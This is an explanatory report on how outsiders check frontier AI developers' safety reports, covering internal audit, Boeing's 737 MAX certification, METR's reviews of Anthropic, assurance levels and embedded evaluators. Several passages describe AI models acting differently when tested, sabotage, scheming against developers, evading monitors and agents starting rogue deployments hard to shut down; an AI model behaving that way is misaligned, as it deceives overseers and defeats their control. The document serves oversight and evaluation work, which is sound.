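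Full access is easiest to justify for charts and minutes, which contain few technical secrets. Procedures are more sensitive because they can show an attacker how the defenses work. Without interviews and incident records, auditors can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether anyone uses it. They also need technical information to check the model itself, but a thief who got hold of the weights could do enormous harm.

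The profession's standards call for unrestricted access to whatever an audit requires. Gomez and colleagues suggest ways to make that access safer, such as sealed workrooms, different levels of access for different auditors, and short sessions monitored by security staff. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain which missing evidence weakened their conclusion. Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold a safety report from them. Anthropic already gives its full risk report to at least 200 employees, so sharing it with a few auditors would add little risk of a leak.

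### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Aircraft certification in the United States shows what can happen to checkers who work for the company they check. AirInsight explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, confirm on its behalf that designs meet its rules. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

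Boeing surveyed members of the program in November 2016, at the height of the certification work, and more than 520 took part. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that 39% of the authorized representatives who responded believed they had experienced undue pressure, four in five of them more than once. In their comments, employees mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both a Boeing expert and the FAA's representative.

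Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of surveyed employees understood how to report such pressure. If both figures are right, pressure was widespread even though nearly everyone knew how to report it. Boeing's chief engineer testified that the company trained its managers on how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited its follow-up and agreed with it.

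Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which is harsh on Boeing, but the figures come from the company's own survey, which a whistleblower handed over. Boeing ran the survey before the crashes, so hindsight didn't affect the answers. But people may disagree about what counts as undue pressure, and the figures don't show how many representatives gave in to it. There is also no comparable figure for checkers who report to someone else, so the survey can't show how much of the pressure came from the reporting line.

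The committee's findings about some representatives are more worrying than the percentages. According to BJTonline, the committee found cases in which a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't pass them to the FAA, and the design changes that followed were inadequate. In those cases, having an official duty to a body outside the company wasn't enough to make the representatives report the concerns to it.

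An internal auditor reports to directors, while an authorized representative reports to the program's managers. The Boeing evidence supports maintaining this difference in practice, but it doesn't prove that reporting to a board removes the pressure.

A board also needs someone who can investigate conditions in person. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, warned the program's general manager that exhausted staff were bypassing procedures to keep up with the schedule, and he recommended pausing production. They didn't meet until more than five weeks later. By Pierson's account, he said that a military operation would stop in such conditions, and the general manager replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organization. Production continued to increase. Pierson later took his warnings to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and the board. The House Committee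 on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that neither responded adequately. Muilenburg testified that Boeing had looked into the concerns and added quality checks.

The committee found no evidence that the production problems caused either crash. Still, Pierson's claims were easy to test. He had written that 38 unfinished airplanes stood outside the factory, and an auditor could have counted them in an afternoon. Listed companies like Boeing normally have internal auditors, so employing some is not enough. The board also has to put safety in the auditors' annual plan.

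### Signs that managers have captured the auditors

Managers who capture an audit team rarely leave a written order, so a checker has to infer capture from changes in documents and from who attended meetings. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to examine | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A risky subject disappears from the audit plan | The auditors' draft plan and the version the board approved | An outside reviewer already covers it |
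| A finding gets milder | Successive drafts, and any evidence that arrived between them | Managers supplied a missing test result |
| Executives attend every meeting between the head of audit and the board | Attendance lists for a full year | The directors also call the head of audit privately |
| Auditors approve a control without seeing it work | Their requests for access, including refusals | Other evidence settled the point |
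| Auditors accept a manager's word that a problem is fixed | The evidence attached when they closed it | The repair was only a change of wording |
| The chief executive sets the head of audit's bonus | The contract and the board's decision on pay | The board set the amount and the chief executive only signed |

Managers should see draft findings, because auditors make mistakes and the people who run a system can correct them. It is a warning sign if every correction makes the company look better and none comes with new evidence. Other warning signs are a run of clean audits during a year of serious incidents and a head of audit who hopes to run a product team next. The audit team's pay and its private meetings with the board are worth checking first, because the board can fix problems with either at its next meeting.

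### Whether any developer has such a team

No known published evidence shows that any frontier developer has an internal audit team that examines AI safety and reports to the board. Schuett found no such team at the leading developers when he wrote, although he noted that companies may keep these teams private or call them something else.

Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they assessed, including OpenAI and Meta, a score of zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's general governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". The researchers couldn't tell whether Microsoft's auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff follow the rules. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, promised independent internal audits of compliance. Anthropic scored 25% for internal compliance reviews and independent validation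 of some risk work, but it didn't describe an audit team. Google DeepMind and xAI each scored 10%.

These scores measure what companies had promised in documents by late 2025, not what they do. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks its signatories to assign responsibility for checking how they manage serious risks, but lets them choose who does the checking.

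*오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대* (유, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary commitment at the White House in late 2026 that extends safety management to outside audits and board oversight. An outside audit doesn't give the board a permanent team of its own, so a checker should ask each company whether it plans to set up such a team.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic also became a listed company in November. Its prospectus and later filings are now worth searching for any mention of an internal audit team. If they mention one, the checker still has to find out whether the team examines safety reports or only the accounts. Anthropic could show this without revealing anything sensitive by publishing the team's charter and the list of subjects in its annual audit plan.

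## Reviewing a written safety report from outside

Most published checks on safety reports come from outside reviewers, since no frontier developer has shown that its internal auditors do this work. An outside reviewer relies on the developer for the safety report, some of the documents behind it, and answers to questions. This material is often enough to catch bad arithmetic and weak reasoning, but it rarely reveals what the developer left out.

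### What a reviewer can learn from documents

A reviewer can check whether the numbers in a summary match those in the body of the report, whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and whether the authors overlooked an obvious way things could go wrong. If the developer has a private version and a public one, the reviewer can also check whether the public version fairly represents the private one. In the practice network example, a reviewer with both the tester's report and the team lead's page would notice within minutes that the count of six and the limit of five were missing from the team lead's page.

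A reviewer who got only the team lead's page would find nothing wrong with it. She would have to trust that the company ran the tests as described, that it chose the documents fairly, and that no other result contradicts the ones it reported. Readers of public documents have even less information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such documents rarely show whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

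Reviewers' questions help most when they ask for facts that someone could later check. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. OpenAI supplied both the model and the answers, so the checklist couldn't expose a careful lie. But written answers make lying riskier. If a company writes that the reviewer tested the same model the company plans to launch, an employee who knows otherwise can cite that dated statement.

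### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an outside audit deserves. They define an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from 1 to 4, and at each higher level the auditor relies less on what the company says.

| Level | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Deception the auditor could rule out | Feasible now? |
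|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, mainly about one system | Much of what the company supplies | Claims that the supplied material contradicts | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering the company as well as its systems | Less of what the company states | Claims that the extra records contradict | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
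| AAL-3 | Broader and deeper than AAL-2 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | More than at AAL-2, but not every serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test the company's account without relying on it | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | Any deception large enough to matter to the findings | No |

Brundage and colleagues claim that auditors could rule out "materially significant deception" only at the highest level. The deception entries for the other three levels are inferences from the access each one gives. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. The top two levels aren't yet technically or organizationally feasible, so a company determined to deceive reviewers could still do so under any review available today.

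Suppose a developer tells an auditor that its safety team approved a launch. An AAL-1 auditor might read the approval and check it against the test results in the same file. At AAL-2, she could also interview the tester and read the meeting records, and might learn that the team approved the launch before the retest. She might still miss this if the company had coached the tester and rewritten the records.

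Because a developer can change a model, its filters or its monitoring within days, Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions behind it and to expire when one of them fails. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and developers to accept standard terms so that no developer can shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate nonprofit would audit the auditors, as a similar body in the United States does for accounting firms.

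Several of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already assess frontier models and could expect more work if developers adopted the scheme. That is a reason to read the recommendations critically. The levels are still useful whoever does the audits, because a reviewer who has to name a level must admit how much she took on trust.

### METR's five reviews of Anthropic

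METR began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and split off in late 2023. Its *Updates*, a dated list of METR's publications, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, as well as separate exercises in which METR staff worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Review published | What METR reviewed | What METR worked from | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal documents, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed with Anthropic |
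| March 12, 2026 | Report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report and other non-public material | Agreed that it was low |
| May 8, 2026 | February risk report, section on automated research | Report and other non-public material | Agreed that it was very low, but because of other evidence |
| October 20, 2026 | August risk report, section on misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only | Agreed that it was low |
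| November 5, 2026 | August risk report, section on automated research | Private report, internal data, staff interviews | Agreed that it was low, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed |

METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk all five times. That could mean Anthropic judged the risk correctly each time, or that METR was reluctant to contradict a company whose cooperation it needed. A checker can't tell which from the verdicts alone, and has to look at METR's criticisms and what happened to them.

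METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the May review, separates three dimensions. Adequacy of information is whether the report gives readers the evidence they need and presents it accurately. Analytical rigor is whether the reasoning supports the conclusion. Agreement with the claim is whether METR itself thinks the conclusion is true, and METR can draw on evidence from outside the report to decide. The separation matters because a badly argued report can still reach the right conclusion.

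The first report did well on all three. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence reasonably complete, meaning there were few places where a little more information could have significantly changed METR's opinion. It found the reasoning mostly clear, with a few issues.

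METR also compared the public report with the full one, which members of the public can't do, and judged that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately and, on balance, had good reasons for them. Both organizations revised their texts during the process, which probably improved them, but anyone checking the review needs the earlier drafts to see which problems METR found.

METR (2026) made such a comparison easier for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report by publishing two reviews, one of the February 11 version and one of the revised text it received on March 3. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. Anthropic had also given METR five passages that it withheld from the public. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but found weak reasoning in several places. One concern was that models may recognize when someone is testing them. A model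 that behaves well only during tests would make a safety report look stronger than it should, and a reviewer who reads about those tests can't correct for this.

### Right for the wrong reasons

The May review was the harshest. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

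Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which is a small mistake, but one answer can matter in a small survey, and the person who left it blank may have had doubts.

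METR also objected that Anthropic's argument focused on whether a model could fully automate research, when a model that only makes human researchers much faster could also bring dangerous abilities sooner. The survey didn't address this gap in the argument, so better survey data wouldn't have fixed it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one. This evidence is reassuring about the model, but the people who approved the release didn't have it, so it can't show that they had good grounds for their decision.

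METR recommended larger surveys with more precise answers, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. Anthropic was already revising the report during the review, so METR again wrote two versions of its review and told readers to rely on the one about the original text. That was sensible, because readers could learn from it what Anthropic had thought good enough to publish, whereas from a review of the corrected report they would have learned whether Anthropic can respond to criticism.

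### What the August report left out

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

The report also disclosed a failure that no outside reviewer could have found by reading the February report. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press, reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for eleven months on platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 contractors and 133 million conversations passed through these platforms. A setting meant only for Anthropic's staff had switched off both the filters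 and the logging. Anthropic searched the conversations afterwards and found no clear malicious use. The February report hadn't treated the platforms as a source of risk, so even honest answers to a reviewer's questions could have been wrong.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called METR's October review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. Its comments led to minor changes that didn't alter METR's conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

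A company's right to veto a review makes the review less informative, even if the company doesn't use that right. Readers of the published review know that Anthropic allowed it, but can't tell whether Anthropic would have allowed a damning one. METR did well to disclose the terms, and it expected later reviews to have different ones.

Anthropic also gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the report's honesty. The model's review described the report as mostly candid, but it found one section more reassuring than the full record allowed and noted that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. The review wasn't independent, because Anthropic trained the model and gave it the documents. But someone who has only the report can't tell that an incident is missing from it. The model could compare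 the report with internal records, which METR's October reviewers couldn't do.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The November review shows what better access can add. It concerned a threshold in Anthropic's policy, which is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress, so that a company makes two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have stronger protections against theft of its models, and closer monitoring of its own AI development, by the time it reaches this threshold. It therefore matters whether the company has already reached it or is only close.

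In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

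Anthropic's public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and the team lead's phrase "limited success on network attacks" was accurate too. But in each case the wording left out the number that showed how close the result was to a limit, and only someone with both versions could tell.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that the company seemed to have crossed it, based on her reading of her colleagues' work and Anthropic's policy.

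METR had spent eleven weeks investigating more broadly how fast Anthropic was progressing, with access to test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes two, so these scores don't establish whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

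METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration and ruled out faster growth in computing power. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted so long. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Readers can follow the outline of this argument but can't check the 80% figure.

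METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check its conclusions. METR had negotiated the right to reveal whether Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw the same material might have reached a different conclusion.

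Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would worsen the risks METR worried about. This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, and it may well be the true one, but the redactions also cover the evidence that would show whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. A second reviewer, bound by the same confidentiality, could check METR's interpretation without revealing the details to competitors.

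Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares, warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Within days, on November 10, Anthropic filed an amendment stating that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 judging that this model hadn't met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

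The timing suggests that METR's review may have mattered, but there is no direct evidence that it did. McCandlish had written on November 5 that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy, so the company was already working on the question. A checker who wants to know what changed Anthropic's position should ask for the internal assessment as it stood before METR's draft arrived.

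### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessing four developers at once. It examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR looked at the companies' use of AI as a whole instead of waiting for a particular model to launch. This matters because a developer may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it.

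Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's posts, collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, these reports drew on its tests of the models and its analysis. Each company decided which of its own non-public information METR could publish, and METR wrote a single public report. In it, METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down.

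No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent all four a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, but told them the draft was a notice, not a request for permission. This was a clear improvement on earlier arrangements in which developers could approve or reject certain reports, although Anthropic still had a veto over the review METR published that October.

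The companies had other ways to influence the result. Any company could withdraw without explanation before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also remove or anonymize non-public details. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment.

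METR also disclosed that its dependence on good relations with developers affected the design of the process and some of its decisions, including how hard it fought over redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions, and each omission may have been reasonable. But readers can't learn from the report which of the four companies had the weakest controls.

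Money seems to be a smaller problem. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably stay funded even if it lost the goodwill of any one developer. It can't replace that developer's internal data, though, and a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one.

### Whether the board saw the same evidence

Even a good review of a safety report doesn't show what the directors read. METR examined two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, dated less than three weeks apart, and its verdict on either one doesn't establish which reached Anthropic's board. In August, the public and private versions differed on how close the company was to its threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the directors should have received the more cautious wording, but an executive may still have summarized it more optimistically in the meeting.

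METR's reviews of the August report also came late, 67 and 83 days after the report. By November, Anthropic had trained two more internal models. If the directors relied on the report in August, they did so without METR's published criticisms. thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust hadn't used its right to request an external review.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to governance records and sending the full audit report to the board. Reviewers could already ask for some of these records: the copy of the safety report the directors received, the date they received it, and any slides that came with it. If the company refuses and no law entitles reviewers to these records, reviewers should state in the review that their verdict applies only to the version they read.

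## Placing outside evaluators inside the company

METR's reviewers could judge the reports that Anthropic gave them, but they could not discover the unfiltered contractor platforms that the February report omitted or see which version of a report the directors read. An embedded evaluator might be able to do both. She works for an outside organization but sits inside the company, with access to its systems and staff, so she can look for evidence instead of waiting for someone to send it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets the standard for this access at the level that a company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers have.

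Nuclear power plants, banks and meat producers have long had outside inspectors on site. Frontier AI developers began the practice in March 2026. Since then, METR has spent three weeks inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, testing how each company monitors its own AI agents, and found new weaknesses at both. Evaluators at AI developers usually have only a contract, not the legal authority of a bank inspector, so a checker should start with the terms of that contract.

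### Ten terms to look for in the contract

Four of the ten terms cover what the evaluator can see. With access to systems, she can open the log from the practice network and count the six successes herself. With access to documents, she can find out what the company did with that count, provided she gets the drafts as well as the final report. Internal messages matter because people often settle things in chat and never write them in a report. In a private interview, the tester can explain, without her manager in the room, why she doubts two of the six successes. An interview isn't private if the company chooses the person, sits in, or learns afterwards who talked.

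A company that can veto publication can keep an evaluator's whole report from outsiders. A right to redact is narrower, but if the company alone decides what counts as confidential, it can still remove everything useful. The contract should therefore define what the company may remove and let the evaluator say publicly when she disagrees with a redaction.

How an outside evaluator is chosen, paid, and dismissed determines how much she risks by writing something unwelcome. Even an evaluator who takes no money can lose the desk and login she needs to do the work.

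The last term lets the evaluator report directly to the board. An evaluator who may report only to the manager who invited her is not independent of management, however much she is allowed to see. Publication can partly make up for this, since directors can read a public report, but they would get it late and without the confidential parts.

### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to an early test of this kind of access. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, sent investigators to OpenAI in July and August. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three people went, two of them from METR. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organization has sued OpenAI,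 but Charnock and colleagues also report six days.

The investigators studied what OpenAI's agents had done during the attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. So they couldn't test whether the model would act the same way in a similar situation, and they had to rely on OpenAI for part of the record. It isn't clear whether OpenAI refused this access or just couldn't arrange it in time. A checker should also ask who paid for the inquiry, including the computing costs, since that isn't clear either.

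The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports. A checker should therefore give more weight to a quoted agent message, which somebody can look up, than to a report that the investigators found no sign of some other behavior, which an unreliable AI reader may have missed.

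On July 28, METR had published an outline of what outside investigators need after an incident. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* summarizes the approach as examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behavior. Three people could hardly do all of that in six days. The inquiry still gave the public an account of the attack that OpenAI hadn't written. But OpenAI decided how long the inquiry would last, and could have ended it after the second day by not inviting the investigators back.

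### What the evaluators asked for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman followed on September 12, promising that OpenAI would give such evaluators "employee-like access". Neither promise included detailed terms, and evaluators soon published terms of their own.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, went first. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, dated September 30, 2026, deals with scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue aims nobody intended. Apollo warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. It proposed that the developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them, and it called its principles a minimal starting point.

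In proposals that followed on October 14, METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, METR also wanted access to code and infrastructure, including training code and the company's simulation tools, comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. METR's plan for assessing alignment starts from the worst outcomes a developer's AI agents could plausibly cause, rather than from the developer's claims.

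Apollo's approach is easier to finish and to report. The evaluator judges whether a claim such as "our models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is well supported, and the developer can't easily complain that the evaluator changed the question. But a developer makes claims only about the risks it has thought of. In February, Anthropic would have made no claim about the contractor platforms for evaluators to disprove. METR's approach is more likely to find such a problem, but it needs much broader access and has no natural end. It would probably be best for evaluators to spend most of their time testing claims and the rest looking wherever they like.

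Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, say more about what should happen after a finding. They want the developer to grant any access that evaluators request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and to share that reason. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A named senior employee would be accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The company would also publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

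Developers have reasons to resist some of this. An evaluator who works in the office for months will come across secrets unrelated to her task, and she may later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, supervision, separate workspaces and cooling-off periods before an evaluator can take certain jobs. Some of these precautions make the evaluator less effective. For example, an employee who supervises her will also see which colleagues come to talk to her.

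Meanwhile, the companies' lawyers were negotiating what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. One of the sources said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed.

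### The terms side by side

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and Reuters reported the main terms. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal computations.

OpenAI agreed to different terms with each evaluator. The table covers Transluce and Apollo, whose terms are the most public. The Transluce details come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the Apollo details mainly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. "Unknown" again marks a question to put to the company.

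| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors have, without model architecture or customer data | Selected models, including unfinished versions | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only |
| Documents | Nothing legally privileged; otherwise unknown | Code, data and training results relevant to agreed claims | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
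| Internal messages | Unknown | No Slack | No Slack |
| Private staff interviews | Unknown | Only with staff OpenAI has approved | Only with researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices | Apollo's own conclusions, in two reports | Transluce's own report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined; METR may dispute it publicly | Confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
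| Payment | Unknown | Unknown | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Termination | Unknown | Four months planned; early ending unknown | Six weeks planned; early ending unknown |
| Direct route to the board | Unknown | Unknown | Full report to the Safety and Security Committee; Transluce can also raise concerns there |

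### METR at Anthropic

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the three on access and publication. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. The exclusions look reasonable, though the one for legal privilege needs watching. Lawyers often help investigate serious incidents, and a company may treat much of the resulting paperwork as privileged. The evaluators would then lose access to those records when they most needed them. A checker should ask how many documents Anthropic withheld as privileged and whether any concerned an incident.

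Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, although it could for the review METR published on October 20. Redaction can remove a great deal, as METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed showed, but METR may now publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Readers will then know that someone who knows what was removed thinks Anthropic should have published it.

The terms don't apply to everyone Anthropic calls an evaluator, because Reuters describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The top tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological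 weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anyone citing a review by one of Anthropic's evaluators should therefore check which tier the evaluator was in.

Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves approval rights while new firms learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. It also said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights once the review was finished. SecureBio may not care about gaining these, but an evaluator that does has a reason to make its first report favorable.

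Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic chose the consulting company as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will fund the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture plainly doesn't meet that standard, and although it may still do good technical work, a board shouldn't rely on it as its only outside source.

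### OpenAI's four assessors

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) called the four organizations good choices and quoted their tasks at length. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't draw out such behavior, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the company's monitoring. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behavior.

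Goodfire's work is harder to count as an independent check. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's refusal suggests some independence, but the possibility of another offer makes its relationship with OpenAI a strange one for an evaluator.

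These four arrangements would give the tester with the practice network little help. They all concern alignment, monitoring or the inner workings of models, so a test of how well a model can break into networks appears to fall outside their tasks. She couldn't easily approach Apollo's team on her own either. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, reports that Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list. Management could therefore learn that she had come forward before the assessors knew what she wanted to tell them.

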